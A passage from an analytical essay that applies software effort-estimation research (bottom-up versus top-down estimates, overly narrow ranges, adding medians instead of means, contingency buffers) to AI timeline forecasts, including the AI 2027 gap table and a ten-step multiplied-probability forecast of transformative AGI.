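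The other early comparison appears to contradict Jørgensen's. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) reports the research in full. Twenty professionals at a Norwegian web-development company read a two-page specification for putting a technical encyclopaedia online, and each estimated the work in about an hour. The project, which had just begun, eventually took 2,365 hours, more than any of them had estimated. The median estimate was 937 hours among the ten people who worked bottom-up and 1,260 among the seven who worked top-down. Five participants said their estimates were lower than their colleagues' partly because they had missed activities.

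This is weak evidence against working by parts. A gap that large would turn up 44% of the time if the method made no difference. The participants also chose their own method, and Moløkken-Østvold inferred the choice from their notes and from videos of a later discussion. Eight of the ten people in technical jobs had worked by parts, compared with two of the ten in non-technical jobs. The technical staff gave lower estimates, averaging 830 hours against 1,345, but they may have had reasons unrelated to the method. The company judged programmers partly on speed, but not designers, so a low estimate made a programmer look competent. The sample is too small to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the job.

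The top-down estimators did not do well either, as their median estimate was only a little over half of what the project took. Jørgensen's review mentions a clearer success for top-down estimation. Several professionals estimated finished projects, and the one who reasoned from similar projects was more accurate than those who broke the work down. But that one person may have been unusually good.

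The two Norwegian studies conflict less than they seem to. If bottom-up estimates are lower because they leave out work, the method will help people who would otherwise estimate too high and hurt those who would otherwise estimate too low. Jørgensen's teams mostly estimated too high, and the web developers all estimated too low. Most software projects run over their estimates, so bottom-up estimators in industry probably estimate too low more often than too high. The obvious remedy for them is to list the tasks more completely or add an allowance for what the list leaves out.

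### Ranges that were much too narrow

Neither method helped people judge how wrong they might be. The seven teams' hit rate was 43% with both methods, against a stated confidence of 86%.

Knowledge of the work didn't help either. In four of the fourteen cases, at least one team member claimed to know "very much" about how to do the design and programming. The actual effort fell within the estimated range in one of those four cases, compared with five of the other ten. The four ranges were less than half as wide on average, partly because one of the others was extremely wide, yet the teams' confidence was almost the same (87% against 85%). Estimating how long software will take may be quite a different skill from building it.

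Connolly and Dean found the same problem in a more extreme form. Their students gave whole probability distributions, and almost half of the outcomes fell beyond the limits that should have left out only 1% at each end. Breaking the task into parts did not help, and neither did changing the wording or order of the questions or training the students in estimation. Only a procedure that encouraged the students to set generous upper and lower limits made a significant difference, and even then the ranges were far too narrow. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, reports that about 60% of outcomes had fallen inside ranges meant to hold 98%, and that attention to the limits raised this to about 70%.

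Jørgensen and colleagues checked whether professionals did better on real projects. They looked through more than 100 projects at six organisations and found only three with good enough records. In those three, the actual effort for an activity was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside its estimated range, but it fell inside the range for only 21%, 33% and 44% of activities. Yet the estimates of total effort missed by only 6% to 15%, presumably because some activities took more time than expected and others took less. A sum of parts can be fairly accurate even when most of the ranges for the parts are wrong, but only if there are errors in both directions to offset each other. Forgetting an activity can only make the estimate lower.

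The twenty web developers had also each given a range, and had been told to be 90% sure that it would include the actual effort. Only two of the ranges did. Both came from managers who dealt with customers and contracts, while all the programmers' ranges missed.

One reason may be that people ignore the percentage. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students for the minimum and maximum effort of a programming task. Some had to be 50% sure that the actual effort would fall within their range, and others 75%, 90% or 99% sure. If effort followed a normal distribution, the 99% ranges should have been nearly four times as wide as the 50% ones. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the other groups. Another reason may be pride. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like incompetence and be useless to the project manager,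 and preferred to give narrower ranges that were wrong more often.

Calibration seems to improve when researchers set the range and ask how likely the outcome is to fall inside it, instead of naming a percentage and asking for a range. They set the range mechanically, for example from half the estimate to double it. Jørgensen's review reports a significant improvement on a set of maintenance tasks. People may judge such a range more honestly because they didn't choose it and so can't use it to show off their skill.

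AI forecasters may not be as overconfident as software estimators. In the experiment with seven teams, the typical range was about half as wide as the estimate. Lifland's 80% interval for the time-horizon gap, 2 to 144 months, was about eight times as wide as its median. Lifland also widened some intervals on purpose, which was sensible given the software record, but nobody will know whether they were wide enough until there are outcomes.

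### Making both estimates

Jørgensen's review recommends estimating a project both by parts and as a whole, then combining the results, because the two methods fail for different reasons. Someone listing activities easily forgets some and allows too little for surprises. The total effort for a finished project includes its forgotten activities and surprises, but that project may be a poor match for the new one, and its total doesn't show how to do the new work.

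The two estimates should be independent, ideally from different people, because someone who has already seen one number tends to stay close to it. If the estimates are far apart and accuracy matters, Jørgensen advises getting more information or another estimator. Otherwise, a simple average is enough.

Jørgensen bases this belief on the methods' strengths and weaknesses, not on an experiment. The evidence for combining estimates in general is much better. Studies in many fields have found that combining several people's judgments works better than choosing one of them, and that three to five people with different backgrounds provide most of the benefit. The software evidence is more mixed. In one company's records of 145 maintenance tasks, averaging two methods was no more accurate than using the experts' estimates alone.

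The figures from the seven teams allow a rough test of averaging the two methods. Pairing each bottom-up estimate with each top-down estimate of the same project gives twelve averages per project. On the larger project these averages miss by 24%, almost as good as the bottom-up estimates (23%) and much better than the top-down ones (45%), because some estimates were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. On the smaller project almost every estimate was too high, so few errors cancelled, and the averages miss by 43%, halfway between the two methods.

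Averaging did not beat the bottom-up estimates on either project. But a manager who didn't know in advance which method would do better, and chose by tossing a coin, would have missed by 34% on the larger project and 43% on the smaller one. Averaging was better than the coin in one case and no worse in the other. (Each pair also combines two teams, so some of the gain may come from having more people.)

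Discussion is another way to combine estimates. After estimating alone, the twenty web developers formed five groups, each with a customer manager, a project manager, a designer and a programmer. Jørgensen and colleagues report that the average estimate rose from 1,088 hours to 1,548, and two of the five groups' ranges contained the actual effort. The groups' ranges were centred closer to the actual effort than the individual ranges had been, but were no wider. On average, the groups still underestimated the effort by about 800 hours.

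AI forecasters who want to follow this advice will find it hard to make their estimates independent. Lifland's two forecasts for the superhuman coder, one from gaps and one from a trend, appear to fit Jørgensen's recommendation, but they relied on the same assumptions about how much AI would speed up research. The May 2025 revision moved both medians later by more than a year, and averaging the two forecasts would have cancelled very little of that error.

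The experiments give no reason to distrust a forecast because it adds up parts. For most of Jørgensen's teams, estimating the project as a whole was less accurate, and it worked well only for those who remembered a similar project and how much effort it had taken. Someone who rejects a list of gaps in favour of an outside comparison therefore has to name finished cases, show that they are closely similar, and know how they turned out. Teams 4 and 6 each had a comparison that failed one of the last two requirements, and their estimates had errors of 109% and 60%.

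## Forgotten parts and the arithmetic of adding estimates

Adding up estimates for a list of parts can give too low a total even when each estimate is sound. The list may leave out some of the work, or the forecaster may add numbers that can't properly be added. Software companies make both mistakes, and correcting one doesn't correct the other.

### Work that nobody listed

Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Understanding Reasons for Errors in Software Effort Estimates*, collected reports on 68 finished projects at a Norwegian company that built websites and online shops. The projects were small, with a median of 45 work-hours, and the staff mostly estimated them part by part. After each project, the person who made the estimate explained why it had been accurate or inaccurate. The most common explanation for a miss, given in 22 reports, was unexpected events and overlooked tasks. In those projects,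 the estimates covered on average only 69% of the actual effort. In another 15 reports, the estimators blamed changes that the client had asked for. Those changes are missing parts too, although nobody could have listed them at the start.

People's explanations of their own mistakes are weak evidence. Jørgensen and Moløkken found that respondents tended to blame things outside their control. None of the 68 reports mentioned pressure from clients to lower an estimate, although developers brought it up over lunch. But the result fits an earlier survey of 112 organisations by Lederer and Prasad, in which overlooked tasks were among the three most important causes of error.

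*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) shows in more detail what planners have trouble listing. It covers 61,817 tasks in 45 projects, whose developers timed their work with an electronic stopwatch. Some plans contained placeholders with no estimate, for example for fixing faults that testing might find. Nichols, who collected the data, thinks planners included them as reminders of work that had come up in earlier projects. Because these placeholders added nothing to the total, it left out work that the planners had remembered. The teams also had a catch-all category for tasks that came up during the project.

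Integration, the work of fitting finished pieces together, has no natural place in a plan that divides a product into components, because it doesn't belong to any one of them. The *AI 2027* gap table may have a similar omission, since none of its six named gaps covers communication among agents, which Schwarz suggested might be a missing gap.

Lists can also be too long. Some parts in Nichols's data had estimates but no recorded work, perhaps because the team ran out of time or no longer needed them. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake by listing an ability that turns out to be unnecessary, or one that comes with another ability and needs no separate work.

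The usual remedy for forgotten work is a checklist. Jørgensen cites a study in which a checklist helped general radiologists read mammograms as well as specialists, but he found no study of how checklists affect the accuracy of software estimates. He later wrote in InfoQ, an online magazine for software developers, that many companies use neither checklists nor their own data on unplanned work. A good checklist comes from finished projects, which show what people tend to forget. AI forecasters can't write a good one for the superhuman coder because nobody has built such a system yet.

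### What naming the parts does to an estimate

Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who answered directly. Listing a task's parts before estimating it is called unpacking. The proposed explanation is that people picture only some of the parts when they think about a task as a whole, and a list reminds them of the others. Forsyth and Burt (2008) found a related effect, which they called segmentation. When people allotted time to each subtask separately, the sum was larger than the time they allowed for the whole task.

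Later experiments show that the effect depends on which parts people name. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 Italian students how long it would take them to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. One group got no reminder of what the job involved. A second was told that it included adding italics and boldface, which is quick, and gave shorter estimates than the first group. A third was told that it included special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, and gave the highest estimates, though they were not significantly higher than the first group's.

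In a second experiment, 101 students imagined getting ready for a date after a jog. Those reminded of the first step, taking off their running clothes, allowed more time than those reminded of the last step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The second group listed just as many activities but allowed less time for each. In a third study, naming steps people would have thought of anyway made no difference. The students only imagined the tasks in these experiments, so we can't tell which estimates were the most accurate.

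Other results are mixed. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found that this did not reduce the planning fallacy. In a research poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthens estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which people attribute to chance rather than to gaps in their knowledge. If that holds up, unpacking may help less with AI forecasts, where much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what a milestone requires.

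An estimate can still be too short even when listing the tasks lengthens it. Suppose a job will take 100 hours, with 80 spent on eight tasks the developer can name and 20 on two the developer won't foresee. The developer pictures the main tasks when asked about the whole job, and says 60 hours. When asked for a list, the developer names all eight tasks and correctly allows 10 hours for each. The estimate rises by a third and the shortfall is halved, but the developer still misses 20 hours of work and can't account for them by estimating the eight tasks more carefully.

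A finished list may also make people stop looking for missing parts. Jørgensen's review cites an experiment on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can break down. People who saw one of these diagrams underestimated the likelihood of causes that weren't on it.

This may explain why listing the parts of a task lengthens estimates in psychology experiments, while the web developers who worked by parts gave lower estimates than those who worked top-down. People in the experiments who didn't list anything had to rely on imagination, whereas someone who estimates a software project as a whole may remember the total for a similar project, which includes the tasks people forget to list.

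### Errors in tasks and errors in projects

If forgotten work is the main reason projects overrun, estimates of single tasks should be about right on average, whereas if people are just too optimistic, single tasks should overrun as well.

Derek Jones, the co-author of the CESAW analysis, has collected hundreds of software datasets. His blog post *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (Shape of Code, 2024) describes the patterns that appear in almost all the data on short tasks done inside a company. People tend to underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. About 30% of estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. Developers don't get better at estimating with practice.

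This isn't what general optimism would look like, but it doesn't prove that missing tasks are the cause either, because the two kinds of data come from different settings. Most of the task data come from internal work, while companies often estimate whole projects when bidding for contracts, where a low number helps.

A third possibility is that the total runs over even though nobody is optimistic and nothing is missing. A 10-hour task that takes twice as long as expected adds 10 hours, but one that takes half as long saves only 5. Jones's percentages are close to those of a lognormal distribution with a spread σ of 0.69, whose mean is 1.27 times its median. If every estimate on a complete list were a correct median with errors of this size, the total would still run about 27% over. The real figure is probably lower, because long tasks make up most of the hours and people tend to overestimate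 those.

In *How to identify risky IT projects*, Jørgensen describes a real project whose developers overestimated more than half of the tasks. The estimated total was still 15% too low, because a few tasks took far longer than planned.

Errors in task estimates partly cancel only if they are independent. Some people consistently estimate too low and others too high. According to Shape of Code's *Effort estimation's inaccurate past and the way forward*, two estimators commonly differ by 25%, and some pairs differ by a factor of two. If one person estimates every task on a list, the same bias affects every estimate, and a longer list won't average it out.

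### Why medians do not add

Jørgensen's *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates* gives the example of a task that can't take less than 10 hours and occasionally takes 40 or 50. Its most likely duration is 15 hours, its median is about 18.4 and its mean is 20. For ten such tasks, the most likely values add up to 150 hours, the medians to 184 and the means to 200. If the tasks vary independently, the total has a 99% chance of exceeding 150 hours and about a 75% chance of exceeding 184. Only the means add up correctly, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means.

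How much this matters depends on how skewed the outcomes are. Jørgensen looked at 440 small pieces of work from one Norwegian company. The typical piece took about as long as estimated, but the mean was 16% higher, so a manager who added up the estimates should have expected a 16% overrun. For a set of 42 whole projects, the expected overrun was 42%, and adding medians instead would still have left the total 21% too low. These calculations treat past estimation errors as a guide to the uncertainty of new work. Some of the skew in the 42 projects may come from forgotten tasks or from bad addition inside each project, so adding the wrong numbers may not account for all of the 42%.

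Few companies seem to know about the problem. Jørgensen paid 44 software firms in Europe and Asia for estimates and examined how they had produced them. Thirty-two added up single numbers that they had either left undefined or called the most likely effort, and only two calculated means. Developers often aren't sure what their estimates mean. When Jørgensen asked a group what they had meant by the estimates they had just given, 37% chose the effort needed if almost nothing went wrong, 27% the most likely effort and only 5% the median.

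The two companies that calculated means used a formula from PERT, an established planning method. The formula adds the minimum, four times the most likely value, and the maximum, then divides the sum by six. This works only if the range is realistic. The typical range in Jørgensen's sample ran from 20% below the most likely value to 20% above it, and with those inputs the formula returns the most likely value unchanged. The narrow ranges that software estimators tend to give can therefore keep a method designed to correct the total from doing so.

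### Lifland's seven gaps

The same arithmetic has a much larger effect on the *AI 2027* gap table, because its ranges are so wide. A lognormal gap with an 80% interval from a to b has a spread σ of ln(b/a)/2.56, and its mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). Lifland's interval for the first gap is 2 to 144 months, so σ is 1.67 and the mean is about four times the median. Treating this gap as lognormal is a simplification, because Lifland and Jurkovic simulated it from several inputs, but they did model the other six as lognormal.

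| Gap | Median (months) | Mean (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | 18 | 72 |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 8 |
| Feedback loops | 6 | 21 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Specialisation | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 22 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 13 |
| Sum | 42.5 | about 140 |

The means add up to more than three times as much as the medians, and half of that comes from the first gap. Neither sum is the median of the total, which a forecaster needs to name a date that is as likely to be too early as too late. That median depends on whether long gaps tend to occur together.

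If the gaps are perfectly correlated, they all have their median lengths in the same run, so the median total is exactly 42.5 months. If they are independent, numerical integration gives a higher median, about 80 months, because in most runs at least one of the seven gaps is very long. The Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, a standard shortcut that replaces the sum with a single lognormal of the same mean and variance, gives about 60. It is inaccurate near the median here because the ranges are so wide that a few extreme outcomes dominate the variance.

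Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7, on the grounds that if one ability is hard to develop, the others probably are too. The same kind of calculation then gives these approximate results, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Correlation between gaps | Median total | Mean total | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 140 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 53 | 140 | 530 |
| Perfect | 42.5 | 140 | 530 |

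Correlation between the gaps makes the median earlier and the late tail longer, and leaves the mean unchanged. It also makes very short totals more likely, because the gaps are more likely to all be small at once. Lowering the correlation from 0.7 to zero adds about 27 months to the median, more than the median of any single gap in the table. But the 0.7 is a judgment, and it doesn't appear in the table's seven rows.

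The simulation behind the *AI 2027* forecast avoids the addition problem because it adds up random draws, as Jørgensen recommends, rather than medians. The mistake is easy to make when adding up the published medians or making a similar list without a simulation. Adding the means would give too late a median date. With a correlation of 0.7, the total comes in under 140 months about three times in four. The mean is the right number for a company budgeting for many projects, because the savings on some pay for the overruns on others, but a milestone is reached only once, so its overruns can't be offset in this way.

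### Allowances for the unknown

A simulation can only add up what is on the list, so a forecaster who expects the list to be incomplete has to add an allowance. Software companies call this a contingency or a buffer. Only three of Jørgensen's 44 companies added one. Buffers do seem to help. In 10 of the 68 project reports, the estimator credited a large buffer for the estimate's accuracy. Those estimates were too high by an average of 12% of the actual effort. In one of the ten projects, the buffer covered most of the extra work caused by the client's changes, and the estimate was off by 11%.

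Jørgensen warns against using a contingency to correct a total that was added up wrongly, because a manager who doesn't know the difference between the most likely effort and the mean can't know how much to add. He suggests accounting for unplanned work separately. The estimator first adds up the known tasks by simulation, then adjusts for known risks, and finally multiplies the result by a distribution based on how much unplanned work earlier projects needed. He presents this as an outline that still needs testing.

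Lifland's 5.5-month row for other gaps has the same purpose but isn't based on any such history. It adds 15% to the medians of the six named gaps. Jurkovic's allowance was 10% and FutureSearch's about 25%. The software record gives only a rough idea of whether these allowances are reasonable. Among the 22 projects that ran into unexpected events and overlooked tasks, an estimate that covered 69% of the work would have needed another 45% to be right. Across all 68 projects, the average shortfall was only 8% of the actual effort. Lifland's 15% is within that range, but websites that take a week to build are a poor guide to developing a superhuman coder, because the work needed for something new is presumably harder to list.

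Lifland also moved the median from the model's December 2028 to 2030. The row allows for abilities that the list had missed, while this second allowance was mainly for mistakes in the model itself. Such mistakes did turn up. The May 2025 revision moved the model's median to March 2030, very close to Lifland's date, and fixing the coding error pushed it later still. Lifland's allowance for the model's mistakes was therefore about the right size or slightly too small.

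Lifland later judged 2030 a better forecast than the model's date, but the group's November forecasts point to an earlier date than either. An allowance can correctly offset one error and still make the forecast worse if another error was pushing the other way. Someone who only ever adds time for the unknown assumes that surprises cause delays. That is sensible for software projects, where forgotten tasks can only add work, but it is less clear for AI, where a new training method might close several gaps at once.

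For the 2026 model, Lifland again wanted to lengthen the forecast to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Halstead, a co-author, changed the probabilities instead. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. This leaves more probability for later dates without requiring an estimate of how many months the unknowns will add.

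### Whether new gaps keep appearing

A critic of the *AI 2027* forecast argued that no allowance of this kind is likely to be big enough. The critic said that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so whenever AI has closed the gaps on a list, people have found more. The critic also pointed out that the forecast's list left out the most discussed gap, the ability to come up with new ideas.

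One of the forecasters replied that with earlier benchmarks it had usually been clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near a superhuman coder. The forecaster conceded that the history deserves attention, since people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. The forecaster also thought that a superhuman coder had little need of new ideas and that AI could already produce some. The definition of the milestone supports the view that a superhuman coder needs few new ideas, because it covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

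The disagreement is about how many new gaps each old one hides. Lifland's six named gaps have medians adding up to 37 months. If we treat these lengths as fixed, and each round of gaps reveals another that takes a share r of the previous round's time, the total is 37/(1 − r) months. Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months corresponds to an r of 13%. An r of 50% would make the total 74 months, and 90% would make it 370. The critic's argument is strong if r is large, but the examples usually given don't show how large it is. Chess shows that people can badly misjudge what a task requires, but it is much weaker evidence about a list that starts from AI systems already doing hours of programming work and ends at a job that people can observe in detail.

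The April 2025 list at least lets readers watch for additions. Halstead suggested one in 2026, when he wrote that "epistemics and alignment" might hold back the automated coder. The terms refer roughly to how well AI systems weigh evidence and whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. None of the six named gaps covers this directly. Halstead also noted that such weaknesses have already limited how much AI speeds up programmers, so a forecast that extends the measured speedup partly reflects them even if nobody lists them. It would miss them only if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skills and come to matter more later.

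## Multiplying the probabilities of required steps

Forecasters can multiply the chances of required steps to estimate the probability of meeting a deadline, instead of predicting a date. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the chances of ten steps and got 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

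The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set human cost at $25 an hour. This definition is much harder to meet than that of the automated coder. A machine as intelligent as a person wouldn't meet it if it cost too much to run or could work only at a computer.

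### Ten steps to 0.4%

Each percentage in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The 2100 column comes from the paper's check of its own method.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 | Why they think it necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% | AI was unreliable and needed huge datasets, simulations or years of engineering for each task |
| Training faster than people learn | 40% | Not needed | People take 20 to 30 years to learn complex jobs |
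| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | Computing on the scale of a brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% | Few jobs are both fully electronic and paid more than $25 an hour |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% | A tenth of the world's work might take 300,000 to 30 million silicon wafers |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% | Governments may fear for jobs and national security |
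| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% | Early AGIs may advise people to slow down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% | A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would stop most production of AI chips |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% | A severe one could kill researchers and disrupt supplies |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% | Investment could dry up |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% | |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five about avoiding disruption multiply to 38%.

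For the algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied partly on earlier disappointments. They collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars and graded 27 as too optimistic, with the other four undecided. (Eight of the 31 came from Tesla's chief executive, so they are not 31 independent misses.)

Whether the training step is needed depends on the deadline. If each attempt at a soufflé depends on the last, an AI chef can't perfect the dish over a hundred attempts any faster than a person can. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" predicts suitable hardware only shortly before 2043, so an AGI that learned at a human pace would not master most professions until about 2073. A forecast for 2100 would not need this step, because the AGI would have time to learn at that pace.

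The cost step has the lowest probability, 16%. They estimated that costs had to fall about 100,000-fold and expected chips to contribute a factor of only 10 to 100, so AGI would have to use much less computing than a brain. They had no good way to estimate how much it would need, so they gave equal chances to ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to 100,000 brains. They then combined these chances with a distribution for chip progress to get the 16%. About nine-tenths of that probability comes from cases where AGI needs a thousandth of a brain or less.

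### Conditional probabilities

The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. For three steps, the chance that all succeed is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The product is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. It equals the chance of the milestone only if every step is necessary and the steps together are sufficient.

A forecaster who lists ten steps, gives each an 80% chance, and multiplies gets 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. Now suppose the steps share a cause, such as whether AI greatly speeds up research. In the 60% of cases where it does, each step has a 95% chance, and in the other 40%, each has a 57.5% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.8. But the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.575¹⁰, or 0.36, more than three times the first result.

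The difference arises because each success is evidence that the favourable cause is present, which makes the next step more likely to succeed. The probability rises from 80% for the first step to 84% for the second, 92% for the fifth and 95% for the tenth. Although 80% is correct for each step considered alone, the probabilities to multiply are those conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

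Conditioning can also lower the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think progress towards AGI would make war and regulation more likely, since rival countries and worried governments would have more reason to act. If they are right, using today's risks for those steps would make the product too high.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers the whole approach unsafe and named its typical error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% in total. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination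 at 75%.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. People condition too weakly, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their beliefs much less than watching it happen. They also overlook ways to succeed without one of the steps. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, for example, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Finally, people are reluctant to state probabilities near 1, so multiplying enough of them makes almost anything look unlikely. With ten steps, the probabilities have to average about 93% for the product to reach 50%.

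One failed forecast can't show that a method is biased, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. The mismatch in March is better evidence, because it concerns the last two stages after the first four had succeeded. But it is still a single case, and Yudkowsky chose it because it went wrong.

The 2043 forecast shows some signs of weak conditioning. In about 60% of the cases that pass the cost step, AGI runs on a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing or less. The next hardware step still spreads the number of wafers needed evenly from under 100,000 to over a billion. An AGI cheap enough to pass the cost step would probably need fewer chips than that range suggests, though training it could take a great many. Full conditioning would therefore probably have raised the 46%.

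On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of the essay made a similar point about Taiwan. If chip production has expanded enormously, much of it will probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would matter less. One of the two forecasters agreed that they might have assumed a distribution of factories too close to today's.

The same critic noticed that the forecast's 62% chance of derailment doesn't fit its timing. By the forecast's own figures, the technical steps have only about a 1% chance of all succeeding by 2043. If they do succeed, it will probably be just before the deadline, which leaves little time for anything to derail AGI afterwards.

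The forecasters replied that a derailment is an event in the years before AGI, such as a pandemic in 2030 that delays a project otherwise due in 2042. Their probabilities were for avoiding such events in a world otherwise on track for AGI. This reading makes the multiplication coherent, but it fits awkwardly with the parts of the essay that justify higher risks by assuming AGI already exists. The dispute also matters less than it seems, because removing all five derailments would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

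Other routes could matter more. The critic proposed three events that might put a delayed project back on track: an international race, breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of being enough raises the forecast to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. These percentages are illustrations with no data behind them, as are several of the derailment figures. One of the forecasters agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

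Another critic objected that many of the steps aren't separate requirements, because very good algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI can work with crude robots. Suppose five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, and success depends on their sum. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the sum has a 50% chance of being above its own average (if the quantities are normally distributed). The cost step avoids this mistake by letting software savings and better chips offset each other, but the list as a whole mostly does not.

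### The case for multiplying

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated much of this. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and they discuss Silver's mistake. They say they described the steps generically to avoid ruling out other paths, and made the probabilities conditional where it mattered. For example, they assumed chip factories and power plants would be built far faster than today in a world close to AGI. The 41% for 2100 shows that the same list can give a high answer and that they were willing to write 95% or 99% when they thought it justified, but it doesn't show that their 2043 figures were right.

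They also thought that being wrong about a step or two wouldn't change their conclusion. A reader who thinks robots are unnecessary can set that step to 100%, which raises the total to 0.7%. Removing all the software and political steps raises it to 4.4%. But these tests change only a few steps at a time, and a shared cause would change most of them together.

The most plausible shared cause is AI that speeds up its own development. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum discussion of the essay, one of the pair argued that an AGI can't help build the factories needed to train it, so forecasters can assume help only from its predecessors, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that is still expensive. This is sound for the first AGI but leaves open how much those predecessors would help. The essay predicts little acceleration, because electricity, computers and earlier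 technologies took decades to have their full effect, and because money limits research more than a shortage of clever people does. The forecaster thought this was probably the biggest disagreement with the critics.

Jeff Kaufman gives a more general defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that a footnote had explained that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that no alternative route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work, and so had no motive to pad the list of ways it could fail. But in an early version of the estimate, the many "other" ways to fail added up to a 75% chance of failure, and Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough.

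Kaufman thinks that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, and points out that businesses routinely multiply probabilities this way. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate the share who continue at each stage. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall share, but gives no data. Such a business can measure each rate on thousands of visitors who have already passed the earlier stages, so its probabilities are properly conditional. Nobody has such rates for AGI, so forecasters have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of the next one.

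*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying the probabilities of steps gives systematically low answers, mainly because people underestimate how strongly the steps are correlated. In reviewers' forecasts for a report on AI takeover, its author found that for 13 of 15 pairs of steps, reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to give the other a high probability too. The author warns against putting much weight on this result, and had seen no good evidence that such forecasts turn out too low in practice. Testing that would require many forecasts made this way whose outcomes are known, scored in the same way as Jørgensen's software estimates.

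### The steps in late 2026

The evidence since 2023 mostly favours higher probabilities for the software steps. The 12-hour time horizon Cotra reported and the superhuman AI researcher Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 make the 60% for algorithms look low. It still shouldn't be close to 100%, because none of the models Hong tested did Epoch AI's work to the group's standard, and transformative AGI would have to do nearly every other kind of work as well.

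Progress on fast training has been uneven, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly anticipated. They expected AI to learn quickly where it can practise cheaply and get an automatic score, as in chess. Much programming is like this, because a computer can run and test the code. They were less sure about tasks where feedback is slow or expensive. The *AI 2027* forecasters also disagreed about these tasks, and the question remains unsettled.

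The cost step has probably changed most. Companies now give programming work to AI, which they could not afford at $250,000 an hour. At least some skilled work must therefore need far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to a brain. If the same were true of nearly all work, only the lowest levels in their distribution would remain. Giving the two lowest levels equal chances and keeping their figures for chip progress would raise the probability of the cost step from 16% to about 73%, and the whole forecast from 0.4% to 1.8%.

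That number is still small because it leaves the probabilities of the other nine steps unchanged, but an early AGI would change several of them. The forecast assumed that AGI would arrive near the end of the period, leaving about five years to manufacture the hardware. If AI can do most research by 2027 or 2028, there will be about 15 years for training, chip production and robots, and a three-year delay from a war or recession will no longer be decisive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks. The arrival date of capable AI therefore acts like the shared cause in the ten-step example.

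The physical steps remain the best argument for a low probability. Better software can't instantly produce tens of millions of robots, and the 2026 results for coding and research provide little evidence about how fast factories and power plants can be built. A forecaster who accepts all the favorable evidence about software could still reasonably doubt that AI will do nearly all physical work for less than $25 an hour by 2043.

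### Opposite errors from the same list

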